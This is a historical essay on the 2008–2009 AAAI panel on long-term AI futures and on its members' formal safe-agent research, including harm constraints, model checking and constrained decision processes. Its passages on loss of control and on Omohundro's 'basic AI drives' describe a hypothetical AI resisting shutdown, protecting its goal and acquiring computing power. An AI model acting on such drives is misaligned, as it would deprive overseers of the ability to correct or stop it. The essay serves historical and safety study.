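# The 2008–2009 AAAI Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and Its Weak Link to Alignment Research

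## What was the panel, and what link could it have made?

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 artificial intelligence researchers who, in 2008 and 2009, considered where their field might lead and what could go wrong along the way. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI is a non-profit scientific society, founded in 1979, that runs conferences, publishes a magazine and proceedings, and tries to guide "research planners and funders". A panel picked by its president had about as much authority as any group of AI researchers could have had at the time.

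Horvitz asked the panel, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. At least four of its members, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Diana Spears and Milind Tambe, had already written technical papers on agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) that must not cause harm. Yet the field that took up the control of advanced AI, alignment research, developed largely around other people. It tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. The name came into use only after the panel had finished its work, but a small group was already interested in the problem in 2008. Calling the panel a missed chance to connect the two groups is an interpretation, and it depends on who knew whom and who read what.

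### The mandate

AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including machines that match or surpass human abilities, and the social, legal and ethical problems that might follow. A prominent part of the panel's charge was to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies might "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. The charge also mentioned the statistician I. J. Good's writing on an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's writing on a coming "singularity", and Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

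Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It doesn't require a very intelligent system. Scientists interviewed for John Markoff's New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) pointed to computer worms and viruses that nobody can eradicate, which they said were at a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Horvitz's later memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes how people might lose control of far stronger systems, either slowly, as the systems are gradually refined, or because the systems improve too fast for anyone to respond.

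The fast route is Good's intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines could improve very rapidly. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) reproduces the passage in which Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote this line often omit Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

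Good's argument does not include a rate of improvement. The gain from each machine to the next might shrink, and a sequence that always rises can still have a finite limit, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *The Singularity* (2009), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. In 2008, people who took the subject seriously disagreed about how fast such a process would run and whether it would run at all.

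Asimov's laws, by contrast, are fictional rules that forbid a robot to injure a human, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself, in that order of priority. Their technical counterpart is a constraint, an explicit condition that an agent's behaviour must satisfy whatever its goal. A hospital robot might aim to deliver medicines quickly under the constraint that it never block an emergency exit. Before the panel met, academic researchers had worked out ways to make planning and learning agents respect such limits on harm. Some used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program or plan satisfies a stated property. This earlier research is called safe-agent work here. By naming both Good and Asimov, AAAI had presented the same 25 people with the prospect of runaway machines and the idea of built-in limits.

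The reason Horvitz gave Markoff for the panel's timing in 2008 had more to do with the public than with any event in the laboratory. He had felt that AI researchers would eventually have to take a public position, and pointed to "the rising voice of the technorati" and to people worried about intelligent machines. He also compared the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture. The panel's mandate, somewhat similar in tone, promised a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which suggests that AAAI expected to calm some fears. Still, Horvitz knew the intellectual history. Markoff commented under the *Imagining the Singularity* post that the article's story about I. J. Good came from interviewing Horvitz.

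### From email to Asilomar

Most of the panel's work has no public record. According to the co-chairs' interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), members talked by email and telephone for several months before meeting in person at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast known for a 1975 meeting on genetic engineering. AAAI dates the panel's meeting to 21–22 February 2009, a weekend, while the New York Times gave 25 February, a Wednesday. AAAI's dates are safer to use because it organised the meeting and printed them in the caption to the group photograph.

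The meeting was private, and Markoff reported that some of those present first discussed it with other scientists in July. They did so on 15 July, in an hour-long session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six members as speakers: Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Tambe and David Waltz. Markoff's article followed on 25 July, and the interim report in August. Markoff had expected a full report before the end of the year. In August the co-chairs wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued", and those words were still in the abstract when a book reprinted their summary in 2012. No final report has come to light since, so the interim report contains the panel's only known written findings.

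### Who sat on it

Most of the members were established academics, and 17 of the 25 served as AAAI president or councillor at some point, according to its list of past officers. Eight were president: Grosz, Waltz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth before Horvitz, Horvitz himself, and Manuela Veloso, Dietterich and Selman after him. Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Peter Stone, Craig Boutilier, Sarit Kraus and Margaret Boden were also members. If this group had declared the control of advanced AI a proper subject for research, heads of department and grant committees would have found it hard to call the subject eccentric. This potential influence is the main reason the panel matters to the later history of alignment research, whatever its members concluded.

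Horvitz and Selman divided the panel into three focus groups. David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which covered the intelligence explosion and loss of control. Tambe, of the University of Southern California, chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and Waltz, of Columbia University, chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges". By August the co-chairs were calling Tambe's group the one on "Shorter-Term Challenges", and Grosz (2015), in the conference slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also described its subject as short-term. Tambe, who had published on agents that avoid harm, was therefore leading the discussion of near-term problems, while another group discussed long-term control. AAAI named the chairs but did not publish which panelists belonged to each group, so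 it is unknown whether Spears, Etzioni or Grosz took part in McAllester's.

In a conversation that Fortnow reported in July 2009, McAllester expected two milestones: "operational sentience", when people would be able to converse easily with computers, and an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer bootstraps itself into a better version of itself and then repeats the process. The second is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. McAllester would not commit to a date for this singularity, but thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. McAllester, who led the control discussion, therefore accepted the premise that worried outsiders most, although we can't infer from one conversation five months after Asilomar how hard McAllester pressed it there.

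Only two of the four panel members known to have written on harm-avoiding agents, Spears and Tambe, can be placed at Asilomar, the one meeting where the whole panel was supposed to gather. AAAI's photograph names 19 people, including those two but not Etzioni, Grosz, Mackworth, Stone, Kraus or Toru Ishida. The photograph may have missed people who arrived late or left early, and all six could have contributed during the months of correspondence.

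### The other community in 2008

Outside the universities, a much smaller group had made the control of very capable AI their main concern. The group centred on the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Reason (2007) reported an audience of about 600 at the institute's second Singularity Summit and described the institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute, called this problem Friendly AI. Whereas the safe-agent work constrained how an agent could pursue a given goal, Friendly AI was about the goal itself and whether a machine would keep a good goal while rewriting its own program.

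Yudkowsky did much of this thinking on blogs. In 2008, while Horvitz was assembling the panel, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length over how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool whose tools were so good at improving one another that it could "suddenly burst out" and dominate most industries, and asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan would work. He doubted that one small project could outpace the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could. Their debate was close to the question McAllester's group considered, but neither man was on the panel.

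Of the papers from this circle, Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) looked most like ordinary computer science. Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not win if it were off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to protect its goal, because with a different goal it would stop winning at chess. Nobody needs to program these tendencies in. Omohundro called them drives, and held that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers deliberately counteract them. The argument assumes a system that plans far ahead and acts consistently on a fixed goal, and few systems of 2008 came anywhere near that. But a safe-agent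 researcher could have immediately recognised the conclusion that designers must build in limits on purpose.

Omohundro presented the paper on 3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis, and his website has a page for the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The event was AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. It accepted 49 of 66 submissions (AGI-08, 2008). In the call for papers, *CFP*, Klein (2007) announced that the conference would be held "in cooperation with AAAI", the society whose president would soon convene the panel. Klein posted the call to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started.

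The panel does not appear to have consulted anyone from this community. Its membership list does not include Omohundro, Hanson or anyone from the Singularity Institute, and nothing in the mandate, the interim report or Markoff's article suggests that the panel invited their views. AAAI did publish an email address for comments, however, and private correspondence could still show that the panel consulted them. Horvitz and Selman sorted outside opinion into a utopian camp, for which they named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and a fearful camp, which they traced to novels and films. An argument like Omohundro's fits in neither. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that warnings of risk "came from outside AI" and that panelists felt they were too alarmist.

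Besides the Singularity Institute, the panel left out researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral reasoning into machines. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that "no members of the machine ethics community were at this event". Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book on the subject with Oxford University Press. The omission of a university-based field makes it less likely that Horvitz and Selman singled out the Singularity Institute. They seem to have invited mostly colleagues in mainstream AI. About two weeks after Asilomar, the outsiders held their own discussion at AGI-09. Its *Conference Schedule* lists a workshop on the future of AI, with Hanson on economics and the logician Selmer Bringsjord on why "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". It lists no panelists among the speakers.

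### What would count as a link

Some connections between two groups prove more than others. The weakest is a shared problem. The panel and the Singularity Institute both discussed Good's intelligence explosion in 2008, but people can work on the same problem for years without hearing of each other. A shared venue is slightly better evidence, because it gives people a chance to meet or to read each other's work. AGI-08 was one such venue, and the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* was another. The book reprinted the panel's interim report as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with replies by Vinge and by the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel, who warned against dismissing the possibility of human-level machines.

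A link through funding would be stronger, for example if one funder paid for both kinds of work or a panelist helped choose which alignment projects got grants. Personal ties would be stronger still, because a student or co-author brings methods and habits that never appear in print. A carrier is a person or group that brings an older line of work into a new field by citing, teaching, funding or extending it. A carrier need not have been on the panel. If an alignment researcher found the old papers independently and built on them, the link would exist, but the panel would not have created it.

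Citations are the easiest of these to check, but they vary in value. A passing mention in a list of related work shows that an author knew of a paper, while a proof or an experiment that starts from the older result shows that the author used it. In a research agenda, a document that sets out which problems a field or group should work on, a single reference can lead new students to earlier work. The panel had a chance to provide such a reference. Horvitz and Selman wrote that members had reviewed research on "behavioral controls akin to Asimov's Laws of Robotics", so the safe-agent work came up in the same focus group that discussed the intelligence explosion. But the interim report has no bibliography, and the sentence about Asimov names no author or paper. A reader at the Singularity Institute who came across this sentence in August 2009 would have learned that such research existed, but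 not that some of the people who wrote it were on the panel.

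## What safe-agent research had panel members written?

Between 1994 and 2006, panel members wrote a short series of papers in which they tried to turn Asimov's laws into rules that a program could obey. Oren Etzioni wrote the first with Daniel Weld, a University of Washington colleague who did not join the panel. Diana Spears followed in 2000 and Milind Tambe in 2001, and Tambe and Barbara Grosz worked on a paper together in 2006. The later authors all treated the 1994 paper as a challenge to answer, which makes the papers easy to compare. Weld and Etzioni had made the problem manageable by assuming a very simple world. The later authors dropped some of those simplifications to allow for agents that learn, uncertain outcomes, decisions shared with people, and incomplete information.

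### Harm as a condition that a planner can check

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts with two orders that go wrong. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot (software robot) told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that have no copy on tape. Both agents achieve exactly the goal they were given, but that goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and nobody wants to list all of that with every order.

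Weld and Etzioni considered several approaches before choosing their own. A designer could give the agent a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world, but the agent would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. A designer could require the agent to prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, but such proofs take far too long to compute. Building harmless reactions by hand would suit an agent with one job, but for a general-purpose agent the designer would have to redo the work for each new goal and for each user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore chose a small language of constraints that an ordinary planner could check while planning.

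Weld and Etzioni worked within classical planning, a framework familiar to most AI researchers of the time. A planner receives a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The framework assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action is instantaneous and has completely predictable effects. They also required the description of each action to list every fact that the action changes, so that the planner never has to deduce a side effect. This last requirement is important because the planner cannot detect a harm that is missing from the list.

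Their stronger constraint has the name dont-disturb. It takes a logical sentence C, such as "this file is on tape or still exists", and forbids the agent to make C false. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start, let A₁, …, Aₙ be the agent's actions in order, and let Wⱼ be the description of the world after action Aⱼ. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n, and for every way θ of replacing the variables in C with particular objects,

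if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. Whatever was true of a particular file at the start must therefore stay true after every step, and it's not enough for the agent to restore it at the end.

The "if" at the front of the formula limits the constraint to new violations. Suppose C states that nobody else can read the files of a user called Gore. If one of Gore's files is already readable when the agent starts, the agent has no duty to protect it, but it must not expose any of the others. Weld and Etzioni had a technical reason for this choice. Rules that must hold outright can contradict one another, and no general procedure can always tell whether a given set of them does. With dont-disturb the question never comes up, since an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint of this kind. Weld and Etzioni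 even allowed dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which looks like a contradiction, and read it as an order not to change whether P holds of anything. (Their reading works if the planner checks the two halves separately. Taken whole, a contradiction is never true at the start, so the formula would forbid nothing.)

The same choice leaves out the half of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot from letting someone come to harm through inaction, so a dont-disturb agent that finds a gas valve open may leave it open.

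### How the planner works around a forbidden effect

Weld and Etzioni used a kind of planner that builds its plan by adding actions, each of which achieves some subgoal. Planners could already detect when one action would undo the work of another, and Weld and Etzioni extended this mechanism to detect harm. They built on earlier papers, including one from 1991 co-written by David McAllester, who later chaired the panel's group on control.

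Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint, using a procedure named violation. The procedure returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never can. Otherwise it returns a logical expression for when the constraint would break. For example, if the constraint is "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the constraint breaks only if Q is also false, so the procedure returns ¬Q.

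When the answer is anything other than "false", the planner has four possible repairs, which Weld and Etzioni called disavow, confront, evade and refuse. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then makes nothing worse. It can confront the effect if the action does damage only when some condition S holds. The planner then keeps the action and adds a subgoal to make S false beforehand. It can evade by letting the effect happen but protecting the rest of the constraint. To do this, it works backwards from the expression that violation returned to find what must be true before the action for that expression to be false afterwards. If none of these repairs is possible, it must refuse to add the action and look for another way to reach the subgoal.

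Weld and Etzioni went through the softbot's case in detail. The agent works under the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that anything that starts out on tape or as a file on the disk must remain one or the other. A user asks for more disk space, and the planner considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes a document called paper.tex. No copy of the document is on tape. After the command, paper.tex is no longer a file, so one half of the constraint fails, and violation returns the circumstances in which the other half fails too, ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the effect by adding a step that copies paper.tex to tape before the deletion. Or it can refuse the deletion and look for space elsewhere.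 If the agent could free the space only by destroying valuable files, Weld and Etzioni held that it should turn down the user's request.

Dont-disturb therefore ranks above direct orders, as Asimov's First Law ranks above his Second. Below direct orders, Weld and Etzioni placed a milder constraint, restore, which has to hold only when the agent has finished. If G is the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) when, for every θ,

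if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

An agent subject to a restore constraint may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again. The second half of the formula covers cases where the user wants a file left uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni called an agent safe if it always respects dont-disturb, and tidy if it always respects restore.

To make a tidy plan, the planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and ignores the mess. Then it goes through the actions, adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan would leave out of place, and tries to achieve as many of these goals as it can. Clean-up actions can make a mess too, as when someone wipes crumbs from a counter on to a clean floor, so the planner must test them as well. But if two actions would both achieve the goal, and the planner chooses one whose mess nothing can clean up, it doesn't go back and try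 the other. Weld and Etzioni never met this problem in the cases they investigated because, they explained, most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse. Their experience therefore gives little assurance about settings where actions are hard to undo.

### What the method cost, and what it left open

Checking one action against one constraint is fast, taking time on the order of e × c, where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the length of the constraint in a standard logical form. Refusing takes a fixed amount of time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial description.

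The time needed for the whole search is much harder to predict, as it is in ordinary planning. Each refusal removes an option, which can speed the planner up, but it can also force the planner to search far deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever. When the planner has not yet decided which object an action will apply to, the procedure blocks every unsafe plan but may cause the planner to overlook a safe one. Weld and Etzioni thought that avoiding this loss would take exponential time in the worst case.

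Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the "right" way to formalise Asimov's law. They ended the paper by asking other researchers whether constraints like these represent harm properly, how the safety of agents relates to the older study of software safety, and whether an agent could weigh a small harm against a large benefit without heavy computation. They also wanted some guarantee about the resources an agent legitimately uses up, and suggested a constraint called min-consume, which requires the agent to use as little as possible. This raised the familiar problem that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses least.

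Weld and Etzioni were wary of extending the method to harm through inaction. An agent that prevents people from harming themselves would need to know what those people are trying to do, and might tidy up while they are still working. It might also turn down useful requests because it spent all its time checking for dangers. They expected users to find such an agent "extremely annoying". They thought the most important question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

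The paper is subtitled "a call to arms". Its authors wanted other researchers to work on the problem, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

### Agents that change their own plans

Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears and joined the panel under that name, quoted this call to arms and answered it. Weld and Etzioni's planner ensures that a plan is safe while building it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) considered agents that keep rewriting their plans after deployment. Such agents can cope with situations their designers didn't foresee, but each change may make a safe plan unsafe.

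One of Gordon's examples was a disaster that people caused. By her account, New York's electric utilities could not meet demand in 1991, and AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. The grid overloaded and AT&T lost power, which brought down its regional communications network. The failure spread to national communications and air traffic control, and air travel stopped across the country. Nobody had checked how a well-meant local change would affect the larger system, and Gordon expected software to make more and more changes of this kind.

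Rechecking an agent's whole plan after every change can be slow, and the agent may have to act at once. Gordon wanted agents that could learn, stay within set limits and still respond in time. She called agents Asimovian if they could verify, reasonably efficiently, that they still satisfied the user's conditions after adapting.

In her framework, a plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram made of states and arrows. Each state stands for a subtask and lists the actions the agent may take there. Each arrow has a condition that determines when the agent moves to another state, which can depend on what other agents are doing. The automaton has no final state because the agent keeps reacting to its surroundings for as long as it operates.

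Gordon's running example is a mission to another planet. A far rover, F, collects samples and delivers them to an intermediate rover, I, which delivers them to a lander, L. Each rover has two states, and the lander has three (receiving, transmitting to Earth and pausing). To find out how the machines behave together, Gordon combined their plans into one joint plan, whose states are triples such as "F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting". This plan has only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible joint states, but ten agents with three states each would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This exponential growth was the main obstacle to checking a team of agents.

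She wanted two kinds of guarantee, which she later called safety and liveness. The safety property in the example is that I never delivers while L is transmitting, so the lander doesn't have to take in new data while it sends old data to Earth. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, Gordon wrote this as □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), where □ means "always". The liveness property is that whenever F delivers, L eventually receives, written as □(F-deliver → ◊L-receive), where ◊ means "eventually". A safety property fails at the moment the forbidden event happens, but a liveness property fails only if the agents could continue forever without the required event happening, which no finite period of observation can establish.

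Gordon checked both with model checking, a form of formal verification that searches all the states a system can reach. For the safety property, the program visits every combination of actions that the agents could reach from the start and looks for the forbidden one. For the liveness property, it builds a second automaton that accepts behaviour violating the property, combines it with the plan, and looks for a loop that the agents could repeat forever. Any such loop is a counterexample that an engineer or a learning program can use to repair the plan. The lander and rovers passed both checks. Gordon remarked that most readers would find it difficult or impossible to work this out from the diagrams, although the plans were very small.

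Model checking had a good record by 2000. It had exposed an error in a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes, and that error would have made the vibrations worse. Researchers had also used special shortcuts to check a system with 10¹²⁰ states. But few of these shortcuts were fully automatic, and none were designed for a plan that an agent had just altered.

### Which changes need a new check?

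Gordon's agents learn by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes to plans and keeps the plans that score well. Before the mission, each agent evolves a population of plans and picks the best. The designers then verify that plan and repair it if necessary. In the field, the agent keeps a single plan and makes one change at a time.

This restriction let Gordon classify the changes, which she called learning operators. An agent can add or delete an arrow in the diagram, or narrow or widen the condition on an arrow. It can also combine two of these steps to move a condition from one arrow to another. Gordon then asked which operators always preserve a property. After such a change, an agent whose old plan satisfied the property can use the new plan without checking it.

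Suppose that the lander's transmitter breaks and L deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. If the old plan satisfied a property, the new one does too, and L does not need to check it again. This is because a plan satisfies a property when every sequence of actions it permits does, and deleting an action removes some sequences without adding any. The same argument covers narrowing a condition, but not adding an arrow or widening a condition, because the plan may then permit sequences that nobody has examined.

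Moving a condition within a single plan cannot break a safety property if the agent could already reach the state at the end of the new arrow, because the move then makes no new action reachable. The move can still break a liveness property, for example by creating a loop that skips the lander's turn to receive.

Such a proof guarantees only the property. A lander that has deleted "transmit" will never transmit at the wrong time, but it also can't send anything to Earth. A plan that permits no behaviour at all satisfies every property under the same definition. Gordon relied on the evolutionary algorithm's score to keep plans useful and left the repair of failed plans for later research.

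For the riskier changes she devised incremental reverification, which she later explained in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*. In one example, agent A must always stay a certain distance from agent B, and A's plan includes an instruction to move from location 3 to location 4 if the path is clear. If learning changes the 4 to a 6, the rest of the enormous plan stays the same, so the program needs to check only the altered part and whatever depends on it.

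Gordon measured the gain by comparing the processor time for verifying an entire plan from scratch after a learning step with the time for checking it incrementally. She used a general method and a fast method designed for one class of property, to see how much time the tailoring saved. For liveness, the general method tested only whether a response followed the first trigger, which in these experiments was equivalent to testing every trigger. In the best case, one of the incremental algorithms was about half a billion times faster than standard verification.

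That was the most favourable result, and it came from comparing one algorithm with a baseline that repeats all its earlier work. Spears told Muehlhauser that the plan was tiny compared with what agents would use in the real world. A larger plan might increase the advantage, because one change would affect a smaller share of it. But incremental checking does not speed up the full verification of the original plan, which has to come first. By the time of the interview, Spears had come to think that formal methods were hard to scale to complex problems, and she preferred to monitor systems while they run.

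Gordon also had to assume that agents can observe or report one another's actions and that they take turns learning. She did not try to define harm. She considered Asimov's law too general to implement directly, so a designer had to replace it with something testable, such as "Never delete a user's file".

### Agents that share decisions with people

Tambe worked on the problem in a California office where software agents were already arranging people's meetings. In 2001 he and David Pynadath presented a direct reply to Weld and Etzioni. A later paper from Tambe's group, *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham, Bowring and colleagues, 2006), lists that reply in its bibliography with the subtitle "A response to the call to arms". Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe set out the same approach at greater length in a 2002 journal article, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*.

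The system was Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and offer its user as a speaker. Between June and December 2000, ten people used the system heavily and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own initiative. The harms were small, such as colleagues waiting in a meeting room, but they affected real people every day.

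Friday's basic difficulty was knowing when to decide and when to ask. The user knows more than the agent, but questions interrupt the user, who may not answer. Horvitz, who would later convene the panel, had published on this problem with two colleagues in 1999. Their rule was to hand a decision to a person if the expected benefit was greater than that of acting alone. Scerri and colleagues cited this work and objected that a single handover is too rigid for a team. If the agent asks once and then waits, one person's silence can delay everyone. Their agents could instead plan a series of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time, and then deciding alone.

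They chose among such plans with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for decisions with uncertain results. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an algorithm called value iteration finds the policy with the highest expected reward. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time so finely. Its rewards reflected the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, with penalties for waiting, rescheduling and sending messages.

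An agent guided only by rewards will accept almost any outcome if it gains enough elsewhere. Users of Electric Elves wanted some things ruled out entirely. They also knew things about themselves that the designers didn't. But few people can express such knowledge as probabilities and rewards, and an agent that learned it by trial and error would make many mistakes while learning. The designers had already built one absolute limit into the rewards, an infinite penalty for rescheduling the same meeting a fourth time. Constraints let users set their own limits.

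There are four types of condition. For each, the user describes a state s, and sometimes an action a, and the agent's policy must meet the condition whatever state it starts in.

| Type of constraint | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching s is 0 |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever reaching s and then doing a is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching s is 1 |
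| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching s and then doing a is 1 |

Some users forbade every state with a meeting at noon, so that their agents could not move meetings into lunchtime. Others forbade every action except "ask" in certain states, such as when the user was in the office at the time of the meeting. The second kind of constraint leaves the decision to a person by requiring the agent to ask, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer.

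If a user's constraints together forbid every action in some state, the agent must never enter that state, so any action that might lead there is also forbidden, and so on back through the model. If this process reaches the agent's starting state, no policy can satisfy the constraints. Weld and Etzioni had avoided such contradictions because a dont-disturb agent can always do nothing. Friday could not always do nothing, because waiting was one of the actions users could forbid, and the meeting drew nearer while it waited.

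Scerri and colleagues extended value iteration to find the best policy among those that respect the constraints, and they proved the new algorithm correct. The guarantee applies only to the model, which can be wrong. A probability of zero means that no path in the model leads to the forbidden state. For the agent to avoid that state in practice, the model must include everything that can really happen, though the nonzero probabilities needn't be accurate. If the model leaves out the possibility that a colleague moves the meeting to noon, Friday's user can still miss lunch.

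### Deciding without full information

Friday's model assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but in an emergency both the agents and the people may lack this knowledge. *Asimovian Multiagents* addressed this problem. It is the only paper in the series that two panel members, Tambe and Grosz, wrote together. Unexpected failures in teams of people and agents prompted the work, and the authors wanted to apply Asimov's first two laws, on avoiding harm and obeying orders, to such teams.

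Schurr and colleagues identified three difficulties in applying Asimov's laws to teams. First, Asimov wrote about one robot and one human, while a team has many of each. Second, words like "harm" are abstract and need a concrete meaning in every system. Third, agents and people may both have imperfect information and must still act on the laws. Most of the paper addresses this third difficulty. They held that an agent must detect this uncertainty and overcome it while obeying the laws.

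Suppose a fire chief orders a vehicle down a street, and the agent driving it estimates a 40% chance that people are sheltering there. The Second Law requires the agent to obey unless obedience would cause harm, and the agent doesn't know whether it would. A sensible agent would first try to find out, or tell the chief what it suspects, in case the chief has not heard. The 1994 definitions help little here, because dont-disturb protects a condition only if it follows from what the agent knows at the start. An agent that doesn't know whether Gore's file is private would therefore be free to expose it, even though its uncertainty is a reason to be careful.

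Spears told Muehlhauser that Tambe's group used partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent has to estimate the current state from what it observes, and that they checked safety constraints within these models. The 2006 paper showed results from two domains, with the laws implemented differently in each. This fits the authors' view that harm needs a concrete definition in every system, but it also means that they had no single definition to pass on to others.

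*Asimovian Multiagents* cites the papers by Weld and Etzioni and by Gordon, along with Tambe's 2001 reply, so future panel members had connected this work in print two years before the panel began. The researchers themselves seem to have been less closely connected. Spears told Muehlhauser that Tambe's group had built on her research and that the first such paper she knew of was from 2006, so she seems to have missed the 2001 reply.

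### Did the panel discuss these papers?

The panel discussed safe-agent research. In its interim report, AAAI compares "prior and ongoing research" with Asimov's laws, and the word "ongoing" suggests that members had current projects in mind as well as a 1994 paper.

Horvitz's 2014 memo gives a better idea of the content. Under the heading "Safety and autonomy", it describes a review of methods that amount to "modern and more formal versions of Asimov's Laws of Robotics". Horvitz then recommends three tools for further work: "logical theorem proving, decision theory, and program verification". These correspond closely to the series, in which Weld and Etzioni used logic, Tambe's group used decision theory, and Gordon used verification. Horvitz also asks how to ensure appropriate behaviour in unforeseen situations, and whether a system could recognise that it doesn't know enough and turn to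 people for help. Gordon had studied the first question, and Tambe and Horvitz himself had studied the second. Grosz's 2015 slides list a need to understand the "specification, robustness, control of system behavior" among the panel's findings.

Like the interim report, the memo names no paper or author. Logic, decision theory and verification are also broad fields, and other people had worked on safe agents by 2008. Spears listed groups at NASA Ames and SRI International that had taken up the subject after she gave a talk at Ames around 2000, so the review may have covered their work too. Still, each of the four papers had an author on the panel, and it would be odd if the group had reviewed formal versions of Asimov's laws and left out its own members' papers. The panel's emails from those months, if anyone has kept them, could settle whether the review included them.

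## What did the panel conclude, and how has that held up?

The focus group that reviewed modern versions of Asimov's laws also had to judge whether intelligent machines were likely to get out of control, and most of its members thought they were not. In AAAI's interim report, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They recommended both more research on these subjects and a campaign to reassure the public. Some of the panel's judgements have held up well and others badly, but the co-chairs gave so few reasons for the most important ones that readers must reconstruct the reasoning to see what later events confirm or refute.

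### Doubts about runaway machines

The phrase "large-scale" does not rule out smaller failures. Panelists agreed that it would be valuable to study methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Gordon's model checking is one such method. Even someone who doubts that machines will ever take over might want to use these methods to prove that a hospital robot will not block the fire exit.

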